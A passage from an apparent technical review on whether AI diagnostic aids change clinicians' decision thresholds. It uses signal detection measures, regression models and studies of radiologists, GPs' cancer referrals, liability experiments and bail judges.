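| 6 (1) | 1.95 | 2.36 | −0.56 | −0.43 | +0.14 |

The three experienced radiologists lowered their thresholds with AI, and the three with one year's experience raised theirs. Only readers 1 and 2 shifted by clearly more than sampling error (the standard error of each change is about 0.16 if the two readings are independent). With so few readers, experience may not be the reason for the difference. Even so, a hospital introducing this software could not conclude from the average that every radiologist's threshold would stay the same. Reader 1 found more cancers with AI (96.9% instead of 90.7%) but also recalled many more healthy patients, with specificity falling from 75.2% to 63.6%.

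*Elbow trauma in children* (Rozwag, Valentini and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to showing a pure change in threshold. The researchers developed two AI models to detect injuries on X-rays and tested both with eight radiologists. The radiologists classified 120 children's X-rays as normal or abnormal, saw one model's result, and then gave a final answer. Two months later they repeated the exercise with the other model. With model 2, c fell by 0.10 and d′ barely changed. Model 2 was very lenient on these X-rays, with a sensitivity of 91.5% and a specificity of 47.5%, and the radiologists seem to have adopted a few of its false alarms.

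A shift of 0.10 is small. Per radiologist, it amounts to about one more injury found among 59 injured children and two more healthy elbows called abnormal among 61 healthy children. Because the paper rounds sensitivity and specificity to whole percentages, the unrounded shift could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.15. The same radiologists' unaided c also differed by 0.09 between the two sessions, but much of the variation between sessions cancels out because each final answer followed an initial answer to the same case in the same session. With model 2, six of the eight radiologists became less specific and none became more specific.

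Model 1 produced a liberal shift of about 0.13, slightly larger than model 2's, but it also raised d′ from 2.14 to 2.40. Sensitivity rose from 82% to 88% while specificity stayed at 89%. Both models therefore made radiologists more willing to call an elbow abnormal, but with model 1 they also discriminated better, which offset the false positives the shift would otherwise have added.

Intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, is an emergency in small children. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, had three radiologists look for it on abdominal X-rays from 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition. The radiologists read the X-rays again six months later with the AI's scores and heatmaps. On average, d′ almost doubled and c rose by 0.39. This conservative shift more than offset the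 effect of better discrimination on sensitivity, which fell slightly, while specificity rose by 16 percentage points.

Most of this result comes from a first-year resident, whose unaided d′ was only 0.36, not far above guessing, and whose c was −0.05. With AI, the resident's d′ rose to 1.48 and c to 0.71. The other two radiologists were already conservative, and their c rose by 0.19 and 0.10, which is within sampling error. The mean shift in c is 0.35, and if we treat the three as a sample of radiologists in general, its 95% confidence interval is −0.56 to 1.26. The study therefore provides good evidence that this resident's threshold rose, but very little evidence about how AI would affect other radiologists' thresholds.

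### The same estimates from a regression

Calculating d′ and c by hand is enough for a table of rates, but a regression can also estimate the uncertainty and allow for differences between readers. The outcome is the reader's call on each case, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Let *T* be the truth, coded +½ for diseased cases and −½ for healthy ones, and let *A* be 1 if the reader had AI and 0 if not. A probit regression, which uses the bell curve to turn a sum of effects into a probability, is then

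probability of a positive call = Φ(β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*A* + β₃*TA*).

Each coefficient has a meaning in signal detection theory. For an unaided reader, *A* is 0, so the probability is Φ(β₀ + β₁/2) for a diseased case and Φ(β₀ − β₁/2) for a healthy one. These match the earlier formulas for sensitivity and the false positive rate if β₀ = −c and β₁ = d′. Coefficients β₂ and β₃ describe what changes with AI.

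| Coefficient | Meaning | Breast | Elbow, model 2 | Intussusception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Minus c without AI | 0.61 | −0.06 | −0.37 |
| β₁ | d′ without AI | 1.93 | 2.03 | 0.73 |
| β₂ | Minus the change in c | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.39 |
| β₃ | Change in d′ | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.68 |

A positive β₂ means a liberal shift, and a negative β₂ means a conservative one. The test for a change in the average threshold is whether β₂ differs from zero, and the test for a change in discrimination is whether β₃ does. Testing sensitivity and specificity separately is less informative. In the breast study, average sensitivity and specificity both rose, as they would if discrimination improved at a constant c, but neither change was significant.

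The coding of *T* can affect whether AI appears to have moved the threshold. *SDT GLM*, a note on signal detection and regression, uses 0 for healthy and 1 for diseased, which makes the intercept z(false positive rate). The negative of this intercept also measures the threshold, but from the average healthy case, while c measures it from the midpoint between healthy and diseased. In the breast study, β₂ would be −0.21 with the 0/1 coding, which looks like a conservative shift, although c did not change.

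Both measures are valid, but they can disagree when discrimination improves, because the two distributions of evidence move apart and a threshold cannot stay the same distance from each distribution and from their midpoint. A third measure is the likelihood ratio at which the reader starts calling cases positive, which in the equal-variance model is e raised to the power d′c. In the breast study it fell from 0.31 to 0.24, so by this measure the radiologists became slightly more liberal, calling cases positive on weaker evidence. A reader who weighed false positives and misses as before would have raised c from −0.61 to about −0.50. A report of a threshold shift is therefore ambiguous if d′ has also changed, unless the researchers say which measure they used. In the other two studies all three measures agree on the direction of the shift.

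Logistic regression has the same structure but uses the logistic curve in place of Φ, so its coefficients are in log-odds. Because the logistic curve is wider, dividing these coefficients by about 1.7 roughly converts them to the d′ scale. For model 2 in the elbow study, β₂ is 0.19 in log-odds, or 0.11 after conversion, compared with 0.10 from the probit model. For intussusception, the converted value is −0.43, compared with −0.39 from the probit model. The two models agree less well as rates approach 0% or 100%, where the curves differ most.

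### Readers and cases as random effects

The simple regression treats every call as independent, but six radiologists reading 258 cases do not provide 1,548 independent observations. If a cancer is hard to see, several of them will miss it, and if one radiologist is lenient, that will affect all 258 of their calls. A model with random effects allows for both. For reader *r* and case *i*, it can take the form

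probability of a positive call = Φ[(β₀ + u₀ᵣ) + (β₁ + u₁ᵣ)*T* + (β₂ + u₂ᵣ)*A* + (β₃ + u₃ᵣ)*TA* + vᵢ].

The terms u₀ᵣ and u₁ᵣ are the reader's departures from the average threshold and discrimination, and u₂ᵣ and u₃ᵣ are the reader's departures from the average effects of AI. The term vᵢ allows for some cases being more likely than others to look positive to all readers. The model assumes that each kind of departure follows a bell curve and estimates its spread. A researcher can then report, for example, that AI does not change the average c but that its effect on c varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly the spread in the breast study before allowing for sampling error. If AI changes how some cases look, the model also needs a case effect that differs with and without AI.

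The main alternative is to calculate d′ and c for each reader and then average them. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017), a tutorial, compares the two methods on a memory experiment with 48 people. They give almost the same averages, but separate calculations exaggerate the differences between people, because each person's estimate includes sampling error. The random-effects model corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the group average, extreme ones most. With 300 trials per person, the correction was small, reducing the standard deviation of d′ from 0.44 to 0.42. The correction would be far larger for the English GPs described earlier, who judged only 44 cases each.

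Pooling all the readers' calls and calculating one d′ is worse, because it can make a difference in thresholds look like a lack of skill. Suppose two readers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of −1 and the other a c of +1. Their average sensitivity and specificity are both 73.9%, which implies a d′ of only 1.28. If AI moved both readers to a c of 0, the pooled d′ would rise to 2 even though neither had become better at discriminating. This happened to a small extent in the intussusception study, where the pooled d′ rose by 0.68 but the three readers' own d′ values rose by an average of 0.60, because the resident's threshold had moved closer to the others'.

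Random effects cannot make up for too few readers. Three readers give almost no information about how much radiologists differ, so the estimated spread depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Random effects also slightly change the meaning of the coefficients, which describe a typical reader and a typical case. If the case effects have a standard deviation of 1, all the coefficients are about 1.4 times as large as those from pooled rates. Comparing coefficients between studies that used different models would therefore be misleading.

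### The risk at which clinicians act

The regressions so far use the true diagnosis to explain the call. A different logistic model uses the clinician's own estimate of the risk. The clinician first states a probability of disease, *p*, and then decides whether to act, for example by referring the patient. The model is

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *p* + γ*A*.

The action threshold is the stated risk at which the clinician is equally likely to act or not. At that risk the right-hand side is zero, so the log-odds of *p* equal −(α + γ*A*)/β. If the slope β is 1 and the intercept α is 2.2, the threshold without AI is a log-odds of −2.2, or a risk of 10%. If the AI coefficient γ is 0.5, the threshold with AI is −2.7, or 6.3%. Under the rule for expected costs, a clinician whose threshold is 10% counts a missed disease as 9 times as bad as unnecessary action, and one whose threshold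 is 6.3% counts it as about 15 times as bad.

The slope measures how consistently clinicians follow their own estimates. With a slope of 1 and no AI, they act on 32% of patients they place at 5% risk, 50% of those at 10%, and 69% of those at 20%. A steeper slope makes the boundary between acting and not acting sharper, and the same γ then moves the threshold less. If α were 6.6 and β were 3, the threshold without AI would still be 10%, but a γ of 0.5 would lower it only to 8.6%. Readers therefore can't work out how far the threshold moved if a paper reports the AI coefficient without the slope.

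This model separates two ways AI can lead to more referrals. AI may raise the clinician's estimate of the patient's risk, *p*, in which case γ can be zero. Or the clinician may judge the risk as before but refer at a lower risk, in which case γ is positive. The *c* of signal detection theory combines these two effects. The distinction is central to the cancer referral experiments in the next section, which use regressions of this kind. The model does not explain how clinicians arrive at *p*. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question by modelling how radiologists update their beliefs.

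The model has the advantage of not requiring the true diagnosis, but it therefore cannot show whether a lower threshold improved anyone's care. It also depends on people stating what they believe. Suppose an AI system displays a risk of 20%, and a clinician repeats that number while privately believing 10%. If the clinician then declines to refer the patient, the recorded risk of 20% raises the estimated action threshold. Random error in the stated risks flattens the slope, and if AI changes the amount of error, the slope may differ with AI. The regression then needs an interaction between *A* and the log-odds of *p*, and a single number no longer describes the shift. Researchers also have to adjust or exclude answers of 0% and 100%, because their log-odds are infinite.

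### What can distort d′ and c

The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally among healthy and diseased patients. If it does not, a change in threshold can look like a change in discrimination. Suppose the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 in healthy patients and 1.5 in diseased patients, and its average is 2 higher in the diseased group. A reader whose threshold is 1 above the healthy average has a sensitivity of 74.8% and a specificity of 84.1%, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.67. If the threshold falls to the healthy average, sensitivity becomes 90.9%, specificity becomes 50%, and d′ falls to 1.33. The evidence is the same at both thresholds, but AI that caused this shift would appear to have harmed the reader's discrimination.

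Researchers can check the assumption of equal-width bell curves if readers rate their suspicion on a scale, because each cutoff on the scale gives another operating point. If the assumption holds, plotting z(true positive rate) against z(false positive rate) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Unequal widths change the slope, and other distributions bend the line. Raat and colleagues found curved lines when radiologists rated mammograms from 0 to 100, which suggests that the evidence did not follow bell curves. In the same experiment, unlimited viewing time raised d′ at the middle cutoff but not the AUC, so they did not conclude that extra time helped. The elbow and intussusception studies recorded only one yes-or-no answer per case, so their data do not allow this check.

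A single c can also hide different thresholds for flagged and unflagged cases, and in the earlier worked example this difference raised the overall d′. In the breast and intussusception studies, d′ with AI assistance measures how well the radiologists discriminated when they could use both the image and the AI output, so its rise does not mean that they saw more in the images.

At its usual cutoff, the AI alone detected 81.7% of the children with intussusception, but the radiologists using it detected only 47.6%. On average, then, at least 34% of the affected children had a positive AI result but a negative call from the radiologist. The radiologists evidently did not lower their thresholds enough when the AI suggested disease, but c alone cannot show this. Analysts can instead calculate d′ and c separately for flagged and unflagged cases and compare them with unaided readings of the same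 cases. The unaided comparison matters because AI tends to flag conspicuous disease, which radiologists also find more easily without help.

All of these estimates depend on knowing which patients have the disease. In the breast study, pathology confirmed every cancer, but 74 of the 129 benign lesions were confirmed only by a year or more of stable imaging. In the elbow study, the reference standard was the joint opinion of two radiologists reading the same X-rays, so d′ measures how well the eight readers agreed with those two radiologists. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, a reader with a true d′ of 2 and a c of 0 will appear to have a d′ of 1.5. If only the diseased group has these errors, the reader will also appear conservative, with a c of 0.12.

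Random errors of this kind affect readings both with and without AI, so they mostly shrink the estimated benefit. A more serious problem arises when the same people label the training and test data, as in the elbow study. If the two radiologists habitually called a certain normal variation abnormal, the AI could learn to make the same error, and readers could adopt it from the AI. The readers' measured discrimination would then improve because their error matched the one in the test labels.

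The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it cannot reveal a threshold shift. Reader 1 in the breast study recalled almost 50% more healthy patients with AI than without it, but the reader's AUC rose only from 0.944 to 0.952, a difference well within chance.

An AUC calculated from yes-or-no calls has the opposite weakness, because it can change when only the threshold shifts, even though an AUC shouldn't depend on the threshold. Yes-or-no calls give a single operating point, which researchers can only join by straight lines to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the ROC graph. The area under those lines is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The intussusception study's AUCs for individual readers were calculated this way. For a reader with a d′ of 2, this average falls from 0.84 to 0.74 when c falls from 0 to −1, while the area under the full ROC curve stays at 0.92.

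### Separating skill from threshold in routine records

Outside experiments, usually only one radiologist reads each patient's X-ray, and some patients' true diagnoses are never known. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, show how to separate skill from threshold under these conditions. They analysed 4,663,840 chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, read by 3,199 radiologists between 1999 and 2015. Because the X-rays usually went to whoever was on call, radiologists working at the same place and time of day received similar patients more or less by chance. Differences in their results should therefore reflect the radiologists rather than the patients.

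Chan and colleagues calculated two rates for each radiologist, both out of all the radiologist's patients. The diagnosis rate is the share diagnosed with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share who were not diagnosed with pneumonia at first but returned with that diagnosis within ten days. If radiologists had equal skill and differed only in threshold, they would all be on the same ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer. Since one more diagnosis can prevent at most one miss, a graph of miss rates against diagnosis rates would have a slope between −1 and 0.

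The slope was positive, meaning that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it. This cannot happen if they differ only in threshold. An analyst who assumed equal skill and used the assignment of radiologists as a natural experiment would conclude that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with it. Skill also varied among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, whose miss rate was 0.7 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th.

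To place radiologists on an ROC graph, Chan and colleagues also need the true share of patients with pneumonia, which random assignment makes equal for all radiologists. Subtracting the miss rate from that share gives the true positives, and subtracting the true positives from the diagnosis rate gives the false positives. The researchers estimate the share at 5.1%. A radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia in 10% of all patients and misses it in 1% would then have true positives in 4.1% and false positives in 5.9%, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94%. The 5.1% estimate depends on their statistical model, and without the model the data only place the share between 1.5% and 7.3%. Sensitivities and specificities change a great deal within that range, but radiologists with more false positives still tend to have lower sensitivity.

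Researchers can infer a radiologist's skill from one operating point only if they assume a shape for the ROC curves, so that exactly one curve passes through each point. Chan and colleagues get that shape by assuming normal distributions, and they measure skill as the correlation between the radiologist's impression and the patient's underlying condition. Skill averages 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The slope of the curve at the operating point shows how many extra false positives the radiologist will accept to avoid one more miss. On average, radiologists treat a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, which means they diagnose when the risk exceeds 13%. This ratio ranges from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th, which correspond to risk thresholds of about 15% and 11%.

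Differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. Less skilled radiologists diagnose more patients partly because they are less sure who is ill and consider a miss much worse than a false alarm. Two radiologists who weigh the errors in the same way can therefore require different amounts of evidence before diagnosing, and forcing them to diagnose at the same rate may harm patients.

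The method has weaknesses that a reader study does not. Some patients with missed pneumonia go to another hospital or never return, and other patients develop pneumonia only after the X-ray. The model adjusts for late cases and for patients X-rayed for unrelated reasons, such as a rib fracture, but the adjustments are estimates. The physician who ordered the X-ray also partly determines the final diagnosis. Radiologists with high diagnosis rates received patients at slightly higher risk, so assignment was not perfectly random. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because the positive slope was steeper in the 44 of 104 locations where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists.

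*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) applies a related model to physicians treating suspected urinary tract infections, and uses machine predictions to help separate physicians' skill from their payoffs, the values they attach to each outcome. In the model, physicians learn about a patient's risk from medical history and rapid urine tests. Both sources are noisy, and more skilled physicians interpret them with less noise. A physician may be good at interpreting records but poor at using a microscope. A machine prediction based on the same records could make up for poor interpretation of the history, but it could not correct a misread urine sample.

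## A change in judged risk or a change in the risk needed to act

AI can increase referrals by raising a clinician's estimate of the risk or by lowering the action threshold (the risk needed to act). Either change lowers c and can add the same number of referrals.

Suppose a GP sees 100 patients with bowel symptoms and urgently refers anyone whose risk of cancer she puts at 3% or more. She puts 10 patients at 10%, 20 at 5%, 30 at 2% and 40 at 1%, so she refers 30. An AI system then shows that the patients she had put at 2% are really at 4%. She believes it and refers 60, although her action threshold is still 3%.

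A second GP starts with the same estimates and threshold, and the AI system agrees with all his estimates. But his practice now stores the system's scores in patients' records, and he worries about how a missed cancer would look beside a recorded risk of 2%. He lowers his threshold to 1.5%, and he too refers 60 patients. Under the rule for expected costs, he now counts a missed cancer as about 66 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, up from 32.

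If the AI's risk estimates are accurate, the first GP's extra referrals will find one cancer for every 25 patients, and the second GP's will find one for every 50. If the AI had exaggerated the risks, recalibrating it would correct the first GP's excessive referrals but not the second's, because the second GP's estimates are already accurate. The second GP needs reassurance about blame or clearer guidance on when to refer. The ideal clinician described earlier changes only the judged risk, as the first GP did.

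### Readiness to refer without AI

Even without AI, some GPs refer more readily than others, and part of this difference carries over from one disease to another. Kostopoulou, Nurek and Delaney (2020), in *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, gave 252 English GPs 48 descriptions of patients who might have colorectal cancer. About a year earlier, 165 of these GPs had taken part in the lung cancer study by Kostopoulou and colleagues. GPs who were readier to refer for one cancer tended to be readier to refer for the other, with a correlation of 0.39 between their two values of c. Their readiness was stable only relative to other GPs. Average c was 0.50 for lung cancer and −0.29 for colorectal cancer, so GPs as a group were much more willing to refer for colorectal cancer.

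The GPs' values of d′ did not correlate between cancers (r = 0.01). The researchers suggest that knowledge of symptoms may be specific to each cancer, but the result is weak evidence either way. With 24 cases of each kind per GP, sampling error alone would make d′ vary by about as much as it did, so even a stable skill would have produced little correlation.

A stable c also doesn't prove that the action threshold is stable. A GP who habitually overestimates the risk of cancer will refer many patients at any threshold, and Kostopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that c depends on how common a clinician thinks the disease is. They did find that GPs who reported more stress from uncertainty had slightly lower values of c, which is a sign that attitudes matter. But to separate beliefs about risk from thresholds, researchers have to ask clinicians for both a risk estimate and a decision.

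### How GPs respond to a cancer risk score

In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) showed 157 GPs 20 vignettes describing hypothetical patients with possible colorectal cancer. For each vignette, GPs estimated how many of 100 such patients would have cancer and rated how likely they were to refer, from 1 to 5. They then saw an estimate from QCancer, an algorithm that calculates the chance of an undiagnosed cancer from a patient's symptoms and risk factors, and could revise their answers. They were not told the algorithm's name.

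GPs' first estimates of risk were higher than the algorithm's in 70% of responses and lower in 23%. After seeing the score, GPs moved their estimates towards it by about 10 percentage points on average. Their inclination to refer changed by only a quarter of a point on average, and did not change in 74% of responses. They switched between referring and not referring in 3% of responses, 48 times towards referral and 47 times away from it.

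Where GPs did become more or less inclined to refer, their beliefs had changed a great deal:

| Change in inclination | GP's first estimate | Algorithm's estimate | GP's revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards referral | 12.4% | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| Away from referral | 22.6% | 3.5% | 7.6% |

On average, GPs in both groups moved their risk estimates about four-fifths of the way to the algorithm's. This change in judged risk is enough to explain the direction in which their referrals changed.

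However, GPs' inclination followed the algorithm more closely when they had underestimated the risk than when they had overestimated it (b = 0.32 points on the five-point scale), and the odds of any change were about three times as high after an underestimate. Kostopoulou and colleagues attribute this to caution, and some GPs described themselves as cautious. One wrote that a low score hardly affected their answers but a high one did.

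Some of the same pattern could appear even if the action threshold never moved. A GP who refers at a 3% risk of cancer should still refer a patient after lowering her estimate from 20% to 8%, and should start to refer one after raising her estimate from 1% to 8%. Her low threshold reflects how heavily she weighs a missed cancer, and she weighed it just as heavily before she saw the algorithm.

The score also did not bring GPs into line with the national guideline. Around half of the vignettes had a risk of 3% or less, yet GPs still favoured referral in 68% of responses after seeing the score. They may have believed the risk was higher than the algorithm indicated, or been willing to refer below 3%. Few seem to have had the 3% figure in mind, since only four of the 94 GPs who left comments mentioned it.

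### Whether the score lowered the action threshold

Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, repeated the exercise with 200 GPs who had not taken part in the 2022 study. After three practice cases, each GP judged nine vignettes: three with a cancer risk of 1% to 2%, three with 5% to 9%, and three with 21% to 40%. GPs first rated how likely they were to refer, from −2 (highly unlikely) to +2 (highly likely). They then judged the risk as negligible (0), low (1), medium (2) or high (3). Finally, they saw the algorithm's percentage and a reminder of their own answers, and could revise both answers.

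| Share of 1,800 responses | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Likely or highly likely to refer | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| Uncertain | 16.2% | 13.1% |
| Unlikely or highly unlikely to refer | 18.9% | 22.7% |
| Judged risk medium or high | 71.4% | 63.7% |
| Judged risk low or negligible | 28.6% | 36.3% |

On average, judged risk fell by 0.14 of a category (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.17) and inclination to refer fell by 0.06 of a point (0.007 to 0.10). Most of the change in referrals came from GPs who had been uncertain and now leaned against referring. The share of responses that agreed with the 3% guideline rose from 68.7% to 74.7% when "uncertain" was counted as a wrong answer. Without the uncertain responses, it rose only from 84.6% to 86.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

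GPs' inclination to refer fell less than the change in judged risk would predict. Across all responses, GPs who judged the risk one category higher were 0.80 points more inclined to refer. The fall of 0.14 of a category in judged risk should therefore have lowered their inclination by about 0.11 points, roughly twice the actual fall. The researchers' fullest regression gave a similar result. With judged risk and the GPs' values held fixed, inclination to refer was 0.05 points higher after the score than before it (0.01 to 0.10, P = 0.011).

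Taken at face value, this means the GPs' action threshold fell. They believed the risk was lower, but they needed less risk to refer. The effect would be tiny, equivalent to one response in 20 moving up one step on the five-point scale. It was also not among the seven hypotheses the researchers set out to test.

The four risk categories could produce this result even if no GP's threshold moved. Suppose a GP refers at 3% and uses "low" for risks between 1% and 5% and "medium" for risks between 5% and 15%. After seeing the algorithm's output, she lowers her estimate of a patient's risk from 6% to 4%. Her label drops from medium to low, but she still refers the patient because 4% is above her threshold. Because the regression contains only the labels, she now appears willing to refer at low risk.

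The labels don't show changes within a category, and these can bias the result either way. If she raises her estimate of another patient's risk from 2% to 4%, the label stays "low" but she now refers, so her threshold again appears to fall. If she lowers an estimate from 4% to 2%, she stops referring and her threshold appears to rise. GPs moved their labels down 429 times and up only 195 times, so the hidden changes were probably mostly downward too, and on their own would have made the threshold appear to rise. Coarse categories therefore explain the result only if enough patients crossed a boundary, like the one whose estimate went from 6% to 4%.

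GPs may also have changed what they mean by the labels. A GP might think a patient's risk is about 6% and call it "medium", then see the algorithm's estimate of 6% and decide that such a small number should count as "low". Her belief and her threshold have not changed, but the regression would again suggest that she refers at a lower risk than before.

Inertia is another possible explanation. GPs could see their first answers, and they left the referral answer unchanged in 75% of cases but the risk answer in only 65%. Some may have revised their risk estimate without reconsidering the referral. Since most revisions were downward, this would leave referrals too high for the new estimates. Where GPs had revised the risk upward, inertia would leave referrals too low, whereas a lower action threshold would raise referrals whichever way the estimate had moved. The regression pools upward and downward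 revisions, but analysing them separately could help distinguish inertia from a lower threshold.

The experiment also had no control group that answered twice without seeing a score, so answering a second time may have affected the GPs' responses. Altogether, the evidence that the score lowered GPs' action thresholds is weak. The 2022 experiment offers a better test, because its GPs gave numerical risks and its data are public. Fitting the logistic model for an action threshold to those data could show whether the GPs referred at a lower stated risk after seeing the score.

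### The values behind the threshold

The 2025 study gives firmer evidence that GPs' values affect referral, and that they still do when GPs see a risk score. After the vignettes, GPs rated from 0 to 100 how bad it would be to miss a patient who should be referred, and how bad it would be to refer one who should not. The median GP rated the miss 65 points worse, and only three of the 200 rated over-referral worse. GPs with a larger gap between the two ratings were more inclined to refer, even at the same judged risk. The association is small, with a 50-point difference in the gap corresponding to about 0.15 points on the referral scale.

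At each level of risk, GPs also rated the benefits and harms of urgent referral to the patient, to the health service or society, and to themselves or their practice. Benefits to the patient predicted referral most strongly. Benefits and harms to the health service also mattered, but those to the GP had no clear effect. Kostopoulou and colleagues found no evidence that the algorithm changed the influence of these ratings. Because GPs gave the ratings after making their decisions, some may have been justifying what they had already done.

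Asking GPs directly for an acceptable trade-off worked less well. The median GP would accept 33 unnecessary referrals to find one cancer, almost exactly the ratio implied by a 3% threshold, and 17% would accept 90 or more, but their answers did not predict whom they referred. A clinician's stated trade-off may therefore be a poor guide to the one implied by their decisions.

### Blame for overruling a flag

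AI could change the cost ratio by changing what happens to a clinician who makes a mistake. If a radiologist misses a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, the patient's lawyer can point to the flag. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how this might affect a verdict, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists sued over a missed finding and decided whether the radiologists were liable.

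In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Missing the bleed was therefore worse for the radiologist if the AI had flagged it, and slightly less bad if the AI had missed it too.

How far this should move a radiologist's threshold depends on how much of their concern about a miss is legal. An extreme case is a radiologist who acts at a risk of 3% and cares about a miss only because of the chance of losing in court. If a flag raises that chance from 56% to 75%, a miss becomes about a third worse, and the threshold on flagged cases falls to 2.3%. On unflagged cases it rises to 3.3%. If legal risk makes up only a tenth of the radiologist's concern, the threshold on flagged cases falls only to 2.9%. The shift could be larger if a flag also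 makes patients more likely to sue, or if radiologists overestimate the legal risk.

When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, half of the participants acting as jurors sided with the patient. That fell to a third if they were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and sympathize more with radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

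A hospital can remove much of the extra blame by changing how it organises the reading. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag.

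Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, argues that such penalties encourage radiologists to agree with AI, and that patients then suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it because no radiologists took part. They do show that clinicians have a reason to lower their thresholds on flagged cases. The GPs in the 2025 study showed no clear sign of protecting themselves, but their patients were hypothetical and nobody could sue them. The data were also too weak to rule out an effect of self-interest.

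### When a recommendation makes an error feel worse

Clinicians may dislike being wrong against advice even if no lawyer or manager ever finds out. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss when they overrule a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. Write F for the harm of a false positive and M for the harm of a miss. Let m be the extra harm felt after missing disease that the AI had flagged, and f the extra harm felt after a false positive that the AI had advised against. The risk needed to act is then

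without a recommendation: F / (F + M)

after a flag: F / (F + M + m)

after a negative result: (F + f) / (F + M + f).

A flag from the AI raises the clinician's judged risk, as it should, but it now also lowers the risk needed to act. A negative result does the reverse.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, can produce these extra harms if people treat the AI's advice as their reference point. If losses count twice as much as gains, a flag halves the odds of disease needed to act and a negative result doubles them. A threshold of 3% would become 1.5% for flagged patients and 5.8% for unflagged ones. The two effects need not be equally strong in medicine. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to answer to an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. This would make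 m more important than f and push clinicians towards more positive calls overall.

In the earlier screening example, the ideal thresholds for a clinician with a d′ of 2 were −1.10 on flagged cases and +1.10 on unflagged ones. If missing a flagged cancer feels twice as bad as missing any other, the threshold on flagged cases falls by a further ln(2)/2, or 0.35. Sensitivity rises from 93.0% to 94.0%, and specificity falls from 93.0% to 91.7%. Among 10,000 women, this adds about 130 false recalls and finds less than one more cancer, or roughly 165 false recalls per additional cancer. By the clinician's original values, finding one more cancer was worth at most 119 false recalls.

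In the model, these extra harms always increase agreement with the AI and never improve decisions by the original standard. They matter most when the clinician is unsure, and in some cases they make getting a recommendation worse than getting none. If clinicians are reluctant to overrule flags, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest flagging fewer patients or withholding advice on borderline cases. The model contains no clinical data, so it doesn't show how large the extra harms are for real doctors.

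The best evidence that recommendations change behaviour in this way comes from courts. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied Kentucky judges who decided whether defendants had to post money bail to leave jail before trial. The judges already had access to a computed risk level. From June 2011, a new policy also recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, while the risk calculation stayed the same. If judges had responded only to information about risk, adding the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

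Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for these defendants. The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased such decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Such decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk must already have been obvious.

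Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A doctor might likewise feel safer dismissing a suspicious finding because the AI did not flag it. Judges may also have read the recommendation as an instruction from the state, which would change their decisions even if they did not fear blame. Another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, gives evidence that public scrutiny affects judges' decisions. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

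The Kentucky comparison would be easy to adapt for doctors, although they work under different rules and their mistakes are less public than those of an elected judge. Researchers could show two groups of GPs the same risk score, add the words "refer urgently" for one group, and ask everyone for a numerical risk estimate and a referral decision. If the group shown those words referred more patients at the same estimated risk, the recommendation would have lowered their action threshold. The GPs in the 2025 study saw only a score, and Kostopoulou and colleagues suspect that an explicit recommendation would have put more pressure on them to conform.

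## How clinicians weigh AI predictions against their own reading

A clinician who sees an AI prediction has to decide how far to change their own estimate of the risk. To measure how much weight the clinician gives the prediction, researchers need to know what that clinician would have thought without it. Agarwal and colleagues collected this information from professional radiologists, and their paper (revised November 2025) gives the most detailed account of how clinicians use AI output in diagnosis.

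### An experiment with 227 radiologists

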